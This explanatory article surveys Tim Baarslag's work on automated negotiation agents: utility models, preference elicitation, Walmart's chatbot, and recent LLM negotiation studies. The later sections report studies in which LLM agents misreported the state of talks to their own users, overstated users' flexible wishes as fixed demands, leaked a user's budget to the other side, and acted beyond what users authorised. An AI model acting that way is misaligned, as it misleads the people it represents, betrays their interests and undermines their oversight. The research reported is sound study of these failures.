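# Tim Baarslag on AI agents that negotiate and cooperate for people

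## How automated negotiation works and why Baarslag wants people to use it

In automated negotiation, software makes, evaluates and accepts offers for a person or organisation, called its principal. Research on it goes back to the early 1980s and draws on computer science, economics and game theory. Applications range from bots that bid in online auctions to chatbots that haggle with a retailer's suppliers.

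Tim Baarslag is a Dutch computer scientist who leads the Intelligent and Autonomous Systems group at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), the national research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. Since June 2024 he has also been part-time professor of Mathematics of Cooperative AI at Eindhoven University of Technology. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work with each other and with people for mutual benefit, and of the risks when they interact. In CWI's *Tim Baarslag appointed as professor Mathematics of Cooperative AI at TU Eindhoven*, he says his goal for the chair is "a foundational theory for making effective and intelligent joint decisions".

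### Issues, utilities and offers

A negotiating program needs a formal description of the bargain. The description starts with the issues open to bargaining, such as price, delivery date and length of warranty. Each issue has a set of possible values, and a deal picks one value for every issue, so three issues with ten values each allow 1,000 possible deals. A utility function gives every deal a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values it. Each party also has a reservation value, which is the utility it gets if the talks fail, so it does better to walk away than to accept a deal below that value. For a buyer, the reservation value might be the utility of a standing offer from another shop.

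The parties also need rules for exchanging offers. Under the most common rules, the alternating-offers protocol, one side proposes a complete deal and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. This continues until one side accepts, one side leaves or time runs out. In his slides for a 2017 award talk, *Computers that can Negotiate*, Baarslag divides the agent's work under such rules into bidding, accepting, and learning what the opponent wants.

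Suppose a buyer and a seller bargain over price and delivery date. The buyer cares mostly about price and gives it a weight of 0.7, with 0.3 for delivery. The seller's weights are the reverse. Let *p* run from 0 (the seller's favourite price) to 1 (the buyer's favourite price), and let *d* do the same for delivery. Then:

buyer's utility = 0.7*p* + 0.3*d*

seller's utility = 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7(1 − *d*)

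| Deal | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Buyer's price, seller's delivery date | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Seller's price, buyer's delivery date | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Buyer's choice on both | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Meeting halfway on every issue leaves both sides worse off than they need to be, even though it looks fair. If each side instead takes the issue it cares about more, both utilities rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and the whole gain comes from the difference in their weights. This trade is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other, because the two utilities add up to 1 + 0.4(*p* − *d*), which can never exceed 1.4, and the trade already reaches 1.4. If both parties have a reservation value of 0.6, meeting halfway ends in no sale, even though both would accept the trade.

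This is what Baarslag means when he claims that software can find win-win deals that people miss. People have trouble finding the trade because neither side knows the other's weights and each has reasons to hide its own. Many also settle one item at a time, which makes it hard to see that they could concede on one item in return for a gain on another. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) supports this last point with a theoretical result. It compares three procedures for agents with private information and limited time: bargaining over all issues as one package, over each separately in parallel, and over each in sequence. Only the package procedure leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

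A program can easily consider all the issues in a deal together. It can score thousands of complete deals at once and learn from the other side's offers. If a seller keeps lowering the price but never moves the date, the date probably matters more to them. Baarslag gave an everyday example in an interview with Science, *How artificial intelligence could negotiate better deals for humans* (2017). A support system detects that salary matters a great deal to the boss, while the employee has put family life first, and suggests asking for a day of working from home instead of more pay.

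### Automated is not yet autonomous

A program can carry out a negotiation without having much freedom to make decisions in it. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, therefore distinguish automated negotiation from autonomous negotiation, which they define as the freedom to negotiate independently. They split that freedom into three separate dimensions, so a system can score high on one and low on the others.

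Trading bots are highly self-sufficient, meaning they can manage without help. "Sniping" agents on eBay, which bid in the last possible second, and high-frequency trading programs on financial exchanges both run without supervision. But most such bots follow simple rules that a programmer fixed in advance, so they have little room to choose how to pursue a goal.

That room is self-directedness. The strongest examples come from research, in particular the agents entered in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest that Baarslag helps to organise. These agents form beliefs about an opponent from incomplete information and choose a strategy to suit. They usually have no dealings with a user, because the organisers give them a ready-made set of preferences.

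Negotiation support systems are built around interdependence, which is the ability to work with others, influencing them and being influenced by them. Inspire, which people have used widely outside the laboratory, assists and trains human negotiators. The humans make the decisions, and little negotiating happens without them.

In 2017, Baarslag and his co-authors argued that three lines of research had each advanced one aspect of autonomy. The field had agents that survived in the real world, agents that chose their own strategies and agents that cooperated with users, "just not all at the same time". They thought developing these properties separately was a sensible way to begin, but probably also why so few systems could represent anybody. They wanted future work to advance all three together, along what they call the autonomy diagonal. In *Self-sufficient, Self-directed, and Interdependent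 Negotiation Systems*, a 2022 update of the argument, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues still wrote that truly autonomous negotiators had rarely reached real-world use.

### The reasons to delegate

Baarslag's oldest argument for automated negotiation is that people avoid negotiating or do it badly. He and his colleagues write that many people stay away from negotiation out of fear or lack of skill, and that this contributes to income inequality, political gridlock and social injustice. They make this broad claim in one sentence, which the conference paper supports with a single reference, to a study of how often lawsuits settle. The longer version, *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (2017), gives each of the three harms its own reference. An agent would spare a nervous person the confrontation, but it is less obvious that it would narrow inequality, because better-off people may have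 better agents.

There is more direct evidence that people bargain badly. Baarslag told *Communications of the ACM* in 2018 that computers could beat the average human in that year's contest between people and programs, "although probably not yet the expert". He has since cited two earlier studies to support the claim that electronic negotiation can produce outcomes up to 70% better than physical negotiation. That figure is the best case, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user should expect.

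His argument from speed applies even to superb human negotiators. In a smart electricity grid, household devices can trade power with the neighbours. For example, a family going on holiday could let the house next door use its solar power for a week and get something back later. Baarslag said in the *Science* interview that such small negotiations might take place as often as every 15 minutes. At that rate, one household would have about 35,000 a year, each worth too little for a person to bother with. Baarslag (2018), writing in the magazine *ERCIM News*, calls the human scale "simply too slow and expensive" for such markets, and adds the example of connected household devices that must settle how much data to share and at what price. He also gives the example of self-driving cars that settle who goes first at a crossing. This seems the strongest part of his case, since the realistic alternative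 to an agent here is a fixed tariff or a fixed rule. However, most of these markets did not exist when he made the argument.

Large negotiations pose a different problem because they have too many possible deals for any computer to list. With 250 issues and ten values for each, there are 10^250 possible deals, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Search algorithms for automated negotiation in large domains* (Koça, de Jonge and Baarslag, 2023) presents algorithms that can search spaces of this size on ordinary hardware. They find deals close to a target utility, deals above a threshold, and win-win deals. These searches cover the most common requests made by 87% of the agents that entered the competition between 2010 and 2021.

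When utilities add up across issues, as in the example of price and delivery, a program doesn't have to list every deal. It finds the best deal for one party by picking the best value on each issue separately, which takes 2,500 comparisons. It can find a Pareto-efficient deal by giving each party's utility a positive weight and maximising the weighted sum, again issue by issue. Finding a deal with a precise target utility is harder, because many small contributions have to add up to the right total.

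The shortcut fails when issues depend on each other, for instance when fast delivery is worth paying for only if the order is large. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) deals with this case by drawing the issues as points in a graph and joining those that interact. A mediator can then cut the graph into parts and work on each separately. It needs enough cuts to make the largest part manageable, but too many cuts leave too many issues on the boundaries between parts. The method finds the best balance for each type of graph and handles many more issues and dependencies than earlier work did. The tests so far involve only two negotiating agents.

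### Many deals at once

Baarslag's recent work is about buyers who need several deals together. In *Multi-deal Negotiation*, Baarslag (2024) gives the example of a magazine publisher that needs two litres of yellow ink and one of red, cheaply and soon, and talks to suppliers in China, Italy and India at the same time. If the Italian supplier turns out to have no red ink, the publisher has to get it elsewhere, which changes the ongoing talks with the other two. An auction could handle some of this, but it needs an auctioneer, and purchasing staff are used to private exchanges with each supplier.

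The ordinary alternating-offers protocol does not fit because a buyer cannot retract or combine offers under it. Baarslag proposes bundles of offers and a rule for adding them up. Two offers for the same ink combine into one with their total quantity, their average unit price weighted by quantity, and the later delivery time. For example, two litres at $40 each in three days plus one litre at $70 tomorrow become three litres at an average of $50 each in three days. A negotiating agent designed for one deal can then judge the combination as if it were a single offer.

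Each negotiator must also tell a central coordinator what it expects to achieve. For this Baarslag borrows from search theory, the mathematics of looking for something good when looking is uncertain. If an agent plans to make offers one after another, and the opponent accepts offer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected utility of the plan is:

*p*₁*u*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)*p*₃*u*₃ + …

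For example, an ambitious offer might be worth 0.9 and have a 30% chance of acceptance, while a modest one is worth 0.6 and has an 80% chance. Making the ambitious offer first gives an expected value of 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.48, or about 0.61, compared with about 0.53 for making the modest offer first. The same calculation gives the probability of each outcome, which the coordinator needs to decide whether to try to get red ink elsewhere.

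The coordinator then has to divide the order among the sellers. Baarslag shows that when only price and quantity matter, it can sort the sellers by price and fill the order starting with the cheapest. With five sellers who each have 20 units, this shortcut reduces the number of combinations to check from more than four million to 105. He leaves the problem open for negotiations over many issues, especially when those issues depend on each other.

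The coordinated buyer was still a research programme in 2024, and the literature a year later does not suggest otherwise. In *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (2025), Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag find that researchers use such varied protocols, terms and utility functions that they have trouble comparing their strategies. The survey covers 22 papers, and in nearly half of them the agent wants only one deal from its many opponents. Florijn and colleagues explain why several deals are harder with the example of a buyer who needs equal amounts of strawberries, bananas and pears for a smoothie. If the buyer already has five bananas and five pears, it must change tactics with the strawberry seller, and an expensive deal for one fruit leaves less money for the others. About 40% of the protocols let agents cancel a deal, and a third require an extra confirmation before a deal binds. An agent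 written for one set of rules seldom works under another without changes.

The size of the market is also less certain than Baarslag's 2024 paper suggests. He writes that 95% of European businesses negotiate "entirely unaided by computers". Later he cites a 2020 report by Microsoft and Ernst & Young for a different claim, that AI has potentially valuable uses in at least 95% of European procurement companies. A company can have a use for AI and already own a good deal of software. There is surely plenty of manual haggling left to automate, but the 95% figure is weak evidence of how much.

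### From a house to Walmart

Baarslag likes to illustrate his research with the purchase of his own house. He wrote an algorithm to help with the bidding, and according to *Communications of the ACM* he got the house he wanted for only $1,500 more than the next-highest bid. He also told the story in *How Computers Can Help Us Negotiate*, a public lecture for Studium Generale Groningen. The anecdote doesn't show that the algorithm helped, because nobody knows what he would have bid without it, and a lucky guess could have come just as close.

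The American retailer Walmart uses a chatbot from Pactum AI to bargain with human suppliers over goods such as office supplies and shopping carts, but not over the products on its shelves. Walmart sets the budget and requirements, and the chatbot negotiates. CWI's *Negotiating with a robot* reports that negotiations now take days instead of weeks or months and that procurement costs have dropped by 3%. Baarslag says this is because purchasers rarely buy these goods and so have little practice, while the software calculates an acceptable price in milliseconds from past trends and the urgency of the order. He expects that any company will soon be able to use AI for negotiations that now require a full procurement team.

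The 3% saving has no baseline or comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of it is due to better bargaining. Some of it may come from negotiating contracts that nobody had previously thought worth negotiating. That would still be a real gain, but it would fit Baarslag's argument about cost and scale better than his argument about human error. The deployment has lasted. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu describe Walmart as using Pactum's agents with thousands of suppliers for "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases at the edge of a company's budget.

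In the same CWI article, Baarslag concedes that AI still struggles to judge what a relationship between a company and a supplier is worth, and to handle concessions made now to keep a customer loyal and secure later orders. Both limits follow from the basic model. A utility function over price and delivery leaves out goodwill, and Baarslag had told *Communications of the ACM* years earlier that anything the user leaves unspecified is "beyond the computer's horizon". He also said then that the agents in the competition didn't look far enough ahead. Shopping carts are a good place to start, because a retailer that buys them only occasionally loses little if the supplier feels slightly mistreated. A manufacturer with only one supplier for a critical part could lose far more than 3% if that supplier felt the same way.

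### What language models add

Most of Baarslag's arguments predate LLM agents, whose messages and decisions come from a large language model. Liang and Xu tested whether such agents bargain efficiently by running 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private knowledge of demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the surplus, the largest total gain the two sides could have made together. These results strongly support Baarslag's view that software can find mutual gains.

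The agents did worse on time, taking 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark of two perfectly calculating parties. If each round reduces the value of a deal, the delay loses 21–34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties are. Liang and Xu treat that loss as a stress test, not as an estimate of the real effect of waiting. Programs can complete a round very quickly, so a few extra rounds hardly matter compared with human talks that last weeks. The stronger models also made good use of the extra rounds. They took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the weakest group, and captured 98.9% of the surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weaker models.

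The choice of model matters much more. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. An agent that signs at a loss has failed at its most basic task, respecting its principal's reservation value. A simple automatic check on profit would catch such contracts, but Liang and Xu deliberately left out the checks and approvals that companies normally add. Baarslag's optimism about efficiency is therefore justified for strong models, but for weak ones only when such a check is in place.

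Other recent work suggests that efficiency also depends on how negotiators treat each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses transcripts from a large competition between AI negotiators. Positivity, gratitude and questions were associated with more deals and more value, while long conversations were associated with impasses. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Dylan Walsh reports that aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms when they reached a deal, but were more likely to end with nothing. These are correlations, and long conversations may result from hard bargains more than they cause impasses. Still, the findings fit badly with the view that negotiation is purely a search through possible deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that people and AI can perform equally well while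 bargaining in substantially different ways.

In one respect, the agents in the Liang and Xu experiment had an easier task than the one Baarslag has in mind. Each agent's prompt included its payoff formula, so it knew exactly what every contract was worth to its side. A person who wants help negotiating for a house or a job has no such formula to give an agent.

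## How an agent can learn what its user wants

An agent that misunderstands what its user wants can bargain skilfully and still get them a bad deal. If the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and delivery a weight of 0.3, but the agent has these reversed, it will concede on price to win the delivery date and score the result at 0.7. The deal is actually worth 0.3 to the buyer, which is less than they would get by meeting halfway on both issues. A faster search or a cleverer bidding strategy doesn't help, because the agent is still using the wrong weights to judge offers.

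Baarslag and colleagues' 2017 list of three challenges for the field starts with knowledge of the user, followed by a long-term perspective and user trust. Researchers had identified the first challenge as early as 2001, but Baarslag and his co-authors thought the field had mostly neglected it since.

### Why people cannot just say what they want

Many negotiation support systems question the user at length before the negotiation starts. But a small negotiation can have 1,000 possible deals, and few people would rate even fifty. Baarslag and his co-authors warn of "elicitation fatigue", which is worst in areas such as privacy, where people are reluctant to engage at all. Someone also has to translate the user's situation into issues and values, which most users aren't trained to do. The 2017 paper suggests keeping two models, a detailed one for the agent's calculations and a simpler one for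 talking to the user.

Even a patient user may not have stable preferences. A person's preference between two outcomes can reverse depending on whether they see them as gains or losses, which depends on what they compare them with. In a negotiation, people often compare their outcome with what the other side seems to be getting. A seller may be content with a price until she learns how much more the buyer would have paid.

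People also care about things that aren't in the contract. The 2017 paper cites the Subjective Value Inventory, a psychological questionnaire measuring four kinds of feeling that predict whether people will accept an agreement. One kind concerns the terms, and the others concern the self (did I lose face?), the process (did they listen to me?) and the relationship (can we work together again?). Better questions about price and delivery won't capture the last three. Baarslag and his co-authors propose adding these psychological factors to the utility function, which is possible in principle but gives the agent still more to ask about.

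### Asking only when the answer is worth its cost

They propose that the agent ask its user questions during the negotiation. By then the other side's offers have shown which deals are realistic, so the agent can skip questions about the rest. It still needs a way to decide which question to ask next and when to stop.

For this Baarslag turned to a result by the economist Martin Weitzman from 1979, known as Pandora's rule. Imagine several closed boxes, each with a prize of uncertain value *X* and a cost *c* for opening it. You may open as many as you like but keep only one prize. Weitzman gave each box an index *z*, which solves

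*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average improvement from opening the box when you already hold a prize worth *z*. The index is therefore the value in hand at which opening the box leaves you, on average, no better or worse off. The best policy is to open boxes from highest index to lowest and stop when the best prize in hand is worth more than every remaining index.

In a negotiation, each box is a possible deal, and the agent opens it by asking the user what the deal is worth. Suppose the best deal the agent knows about is worth 0.70, and each question subtracts 0.02 for the user's time and annoyance.

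| Deal | Possible values (equal chances) | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.75 or 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

For deal A, solving 0.02 = ½(0.9 − *z*) gives an index *z* of 0.86. For deal B, solving 0.02 = ½(0.75 − *z*) gives 0.71. The agent asks about A first because its index is higher, although A is worse on average. If A turns out to be worth 0.9, the agent stops, because B cannot be worth more. If A is worth only 0.3, the agent still has its deal worth 0.70, and it asks about B because B's index of 0.71 is slightly higher.

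This policy yields 0.7825 on average after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. Starting with B yields 0.7725, because the agent then always has to ask about A too. A bad answer about A does little damage because the agent can ignore that deal, so only the chance of a good answer matters.

Pandora can always keep her prize, but an agent's opponent can refuse a deal. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) accounts for this by changing what is in the box. If the opponent accepts a deal with probability *p*, and the agent expects α from carrying on after a refusal, the box contains *pX* + (1 − *p*)α. Suppose the seller would accept deal A only one time in ten, and the agent expects 0.70 after a refusal. The index of A then falls from 0.86 to 0.68, so the question is no longer worth asking.

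Baarslag and Gerding prove that this policy is optimal, assuming that the user's answers are exact, that the agent may only propose or accept deals whose value it has already learned, and that the value of each deal is independent of the others. The last assumption is the least realistic. A user who dislikes late delivery in one deal will probably dislike it in the next, but this agent would have to ask again. Baarslag and Gerding acknowledge that when utilities add up across issues, asking about the weight of each issue may be more efficient. They also set α by a rule of thumb, because calculating it exactly would take too long.

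They tested the policy in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. It beat four other ways of choosing questions, including asking about everything and asking about the deals with the highest expected value, whenever a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. Above about 0.65, the best course was to ask nothing and walk away. The simulation made the agent's task easier by drawing the user's true values from the same probabilities that the agent started with. A real agent's starting estimates could be badly wrong, and if they wrongly rate a deal as certain to be poor, the agent will never ask about it.

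*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) drops some of these restrictions. Its agent can learn from partial answers, such as whether a deal is worth more than 0.6, and can make offers whose value is still uncertain. Instead of using Pandora's rule, the agent directly calculates the expected gain from each possible question. It works out its best sequence of offers after each possible answer, averages the values of those sequences, and subtracts the value it expects without asking. It then asks the question whose gain exceeds its cost by the most, or asks nothing if no gain exceeds the cost.

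Their example is a household that can offer a neighbour either battery capacity now or some energy in 15 minutes. Say the battery deal is worth 0.70, and the energy deal is worth anything from 0.5 to 1, with an average of 0.75. Without further information, the agent should propose the energy deal first. It could ask whether that deal is worth more than 0.75. A "no" would lower the deal's average to 0.625, and the agent would propose the battery deal first instead. This switch gains 0.075 if the neighbour would accept either deal. If the chance of a "no" is 50% and the neighbour accepts each deal with a probability of 80%, the question is worth ½ × 0.075 × 0.64, or 0.024. If the battery deal were worth only 0.60, the agent would keep the same order whatever the answer, so the question would be worth nothing.

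This agent looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together. In three scenarios from the 2012 negotiation competition, it still beat agents that chose the questions most informative about the user in general, no matter how much utility was deducted for each question. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as the deduction was less than 6% of the highest possible utility. An agent therefore shouldn't try to learn everything about its user's preferences, since many of them concern deals that will never happen. In these tests, however, the simulated user always answered truthfully, and the simulated opponent never made an offer of its own.

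Neither paper measures how much of a burden a question is to the user. Both assume a burden, try a range of values for it and leave its measurement to future work. The right number of questions depends heavily on this burden, and patience varies from person to person, so the agent has to learn this preference too. The problem did gain attention. In 2019, *Preference Learning in Automated Negotiation Using Gaussian Uncertainty Models*, by Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, proposed a model that alternates questions to the user with bargaining moves. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, the 2020 competition gave agents only a partial ranking of deals and penalized them for further questions.

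### A test with people and their own phones

Real users are less orderly than simulated ones. In *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty*, Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues (2022) asked 132 students at the University of Southampton to trade access to data on their phones for money. The data were contacts, text messages, photos, browsing history and the list of installed apps. To make the choice feel real, the researchers falsely told participants that anything they shared would appear on a public website.

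Each participant went through eight rounds in one of four groups of 33. One group could only accept or decline a whole bundle of permissions. A second group could change individual permissions and request a new price, without any agent. In the other two groups, an agent negotiated a first proposal, which the participant could accept or change in the same way. One agent learned from each person's corrections, and the other sorted people into three types by how much they generally shared.

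People who could negotiate shared their data about 2.5 times as often as those with the all-or-nothing choice. Participants regretted about 16% of the permissions they granted, with no significant difference between the groups. Filipczuk and her co-authors consider this a good result for both sides. But the rate is per permission granted, so people who share 2.5 times as often also regret about 2.5 times as many permissions. With 33 people in a group, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the rate.

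The main result provides little evidence about delegation, because the group without an agent also shared much more than the all-or-nothing group. People shared more because they could refuse to share their photos and still sell their contacts. Participants in the agent groups did not know an agent was involved, and they had the final say on every permission. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would let an agent decide for them, or be happy with the outcome if they did.

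It does provide some evidence on how well an agent can guess. Participants kept 65% of the settings proposed by the agent that sorted them into types, only slightly more than the 61% they kept when settings were chosen at random. They kept 59% of the settings from the agent that learned about each person individually, but that agent improved with practice and had overtaken the type-based one by the seventh round. On a 20-point scale, perceived effort averaged 3.6 with the type-based agent, 5.3 for negotiating by hand and 5.9 with the individual learner, so an agent that is still learning may take more effort than negotiating by hand.

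The researchers also found that people's choices quickly contradict each other, so often no set of weights fits all of them. Their agents had to use the weights that fitted best, unlike the 2015 model, which had exact answers.

### When preferences change

Baarslag and colleagues point out that preferences can drift over weeks or months, and that an agent that keeps acting on old answers will pursue goals its user no longer has. It will go on making poor deals unless the user notices and loses trust in it. For example, a household that told its agent in winter to keep the battery full may want something different after buying an electric car.

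They conclude that an agent that serves a user for a long time needs more contact with that user and should act less freely. It should check its model of the user from time to time, and ask again whenever the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. This contradicts the common expectation that an assistant needs less supervision the longer it has worked for someone. In terms of Pandora's rule, an open box slowly closes again, which Weitzman's result does not cover.

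Questions are also more worthwhile when an agent serves its user for a long time, because one answer can improve many deals. A single question about the battery could easily be worth asking in a household whose devices trade all day, while the same amount of questioning would have to be justified by one negotiation if the user were buying a house. The argument for more contact with the user is therefore strongest in the energy markets that Baarslag often uses as examples, provided the agent can tell when its user's preferences have changed.

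### Instructions in plain language

All these methods give the agent a numerical model of the user's wishes, but an LLM agent seems not to need one. A user can write that she wants a flat near the station, preferably for under €1,500, and would rather not move before June. Nobody has to define the issues in advance, and she can mention a wish that no designer thought of. This removes much of the modelling work that Baarslag and his co-authors expected to require experts.

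Users still have difficulty knowing and saying what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. An agent that saw only a person's past choices predicted 74% of their new ones, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the instructions. Two past choices were as useful as the written instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, the gap disappeared, so the problem was how people described their preferences.

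The difference of three percentage points is small, and a quarter of the participants did better with written instructions. More troubling is that people could not tell which method suited them, because users who cannot see that an agent misrepresents them have no reason to correct it. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, they chose the better one only about half the time. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (Liu, 2026) mentions a similar result from a pilot by Anthropic, whose employees did not notice differences in the quality of the agents that traded for them.

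An LLM agent could make up for vague instructions by asking good questions. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests this with simulated users who want help with shopping or travel. The models coped fairly well with details the user had forgotten to mention. They did worse when they had to find an acceptable substitute for an impossible wish, or when the user formed a new wish only after seeing an option. Even the best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Instructing the models to consider explicitly what they didn't know about the user made no real difference. Newer models may well do better than Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025.

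Wishes that form along the way are also a problem for Pandora's rule, which assumes that the user can already answer the agent's questions. Someone who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes cannot say what they are worth to her until the agent shows her a pair.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related failure. Leading models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences settle a choice from cases where they leave it open. An agent may then do something the user never authorised and present it as the user's wish. The older work is therefore still useful, but for a different reason. LLM agents don't need to start with a utility function, but they lack a reliable estimate of their own uncertainty about the user, and the 2015 and 2017 papers use such an estimate to decide when to ask.

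Knowing the user's preferences isn't always enough either. In the experiments in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), the final deals between LLM agents depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how the two sides valued each issue. A conventional agent that scores every deal with a utility function would not make this mistake, so there is a good case for using a language model for the conversation and a separate program to score the deals.

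*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of having an agent ask its user questions during a negotiation. The test covered 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games. Agents that had to consult a simulated user earned 13.7% more on average than agents whose prompts contained all of the user's private information. When the user took part only in the opening consultation, the gain was 7.0%, so about half of the benefit came from later contact.

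This supports asking along the way, but part of the gain probably came from harder bargaining, because agents with a user also made more aggressive opening offers on average and conceded more slowly. User contact made no significant difference in the two games where each side privately valued several kinds of item. Those games are the closest to the trade between price and delivery, where knowing the user's weights should matter most.

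Contact with the user also created new errors. The share of negotiations in which an agent presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand rose from 3% to 17%. One user had described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. In 13% of negotiations, agents misreported the state of the talks to their own user, who then had to answer questions based on false information. This rate also varied widely between models, from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

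More user involvement can also make the deals worse. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. Participants preferred an adviser (44%) to an agent that acted for them (19%), but only access to an agent that acted for them significantly increased the group's total gains. People often changed or ignored the adviser's good proposals. However, the experimenters had assigned every player's values, so there were no preferences to discover. The result suggests that users should spend their time telling the agent what they want and leave more of the individual offers to it.

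An agent that learns more about its user can also disclose more. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that developers have built LLM agents to help the person they are talking to, while a negotiating agent has to protect its user from that person. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. To address this problem, its researchers trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, against a second model that tried to infer the user's secrets. The small model did better on Li and Shi's loyalty test than an earlier model twice its size.

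## Trust, fairness and responsibility when an agent bargains for someone

Even an agent that knows exactly what its user wants can do little until the user lets it act. In their 2017 paper, Baarslag and colleagues describe how the agents that could do the most for people are also the hardest to get them to accept. An agent is useful in proportion to how much it can affect the user's money, well-being or reputation without asking, but people give up control only if they understand how the agent reasons and what its actions may lead to.

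### Handing over control

One remedy they propose is to show the user the range of possible outcomes in advance. When little is at stake, a simple guarantee may be enough, like the price range Uber gives for a ride, and users can judge for themselves how the agent does on average. When a bad outcome would do serious harm, the agent should also report a measure of risk, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average result across a chosen percentage of the worst outcomes.

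Suppose a bold strategy gives the user a utility of 0.9 in 80% of negotiations, 0.4 in 15% and 0.1 in 5%. A cautious strategy gives 0.7 in 90% and 0.6 in the other 10%. The bold strategy is better on average, at 0.785 against 0.69, but in the worst tenth of cases it averages 0.25, while the cautious one gives 0.6. A company that buys printer paper every week should choose the bold strategy, but a family buying a house has good reason to choose the cautious one.

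Such figures depend on a good model of how opponents behave, which an agent in a new market won't have. The agent can more easily guarantee a worst case, because it can refuse every deal below the user's reservation value. With LLM agents, the user also has to rely on the agent's reports, and such reports were sometimes false in the experiment by Pan and colleagues.

Baarslag and his co-authors also want users to set principles that limit the means an agent may use. For example, a user could forbid the agent to mention her divorce or to invent a rival offer.

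Their remaining proposal is for the person and the agent to pass control back and forth. A union's negotiator, for example, can agree to deals within certain margins but has to consult the union about anything else. The 2017 paper proposes a similar team on each side of the table, with at least one person and one agent. The agent does most of the searching for possible agreements, and the person responds with feedback and new input. The paper leaves when and how often control should change hands as a research question.

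Baarslag later told CWI, in a discussion of Walmart's chatbot, that people still had the final say on the price and on accepting the deal. He expected this to change gradually, and said the software's proposal "may eventually become an automatically approved negotiation". He said that two bots closing a deal independently is "ultimately the goal", although the field had not reached it yet.

This forecast fits poorly with the 2017 argument that, because preferences drift, an agent needs more contact with its user the longer it serves. The two are easier to reconcile for a company than for a household, whose wishes are less settled. A company can write down its budget and requirements and automatically approve everything within them.

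### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Zhu and colleagues tested shared control directly in an experiment where people traded coloured chips in groups of three. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, which the other two could accept or decline. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help.

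| Help available | Share of possible gains achieved | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

If access to a delegate made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Correcting for the three kinds of help tested raises that figure to 10%, so the evidence for an advantage is only suggestive. The comparison is also indirect, because the result without help comes from an earlier experiment with 72 people.

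The adviser and the delegate used the same model, so the difference probably comes from what people did with the model's proposals. Players sent the adviser's offers unchanged only 71% of the time. With the coach, they kept their own original offer in 70% of cases. The delegate tended to propose large, uneven swaps that benefited both sides, and people's edits removed these. Without help, people tend to make cautious trades and treat one-for-one swaps as fair.

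Much of the benefit seems to have gone to people who did not use the delegate for their own proposals. They each earned 21.8% of the possible group gains, compared with 17.9% for players in the earlier experiment and 20.1% for those who did use it. They received better offers from the others. This difference also loses statistical significance after correction, but it suggests a problem for adoption, since people can benefit from others' delegation without delegating themselves.

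The adviser is the closest of the three to the teams that Baarslag and his co-authors envisage, and it achieved almost nothing. A person's feedback can remove the trades that the agent is meant to find. But the game was a harsh test of their idea, because players had no wishes of their own to contribute and nobody had told them that the agent was better at the game than most people. Each player also had only one game with each kind of help, which is little time to learn when to trust it.

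### Project Deal

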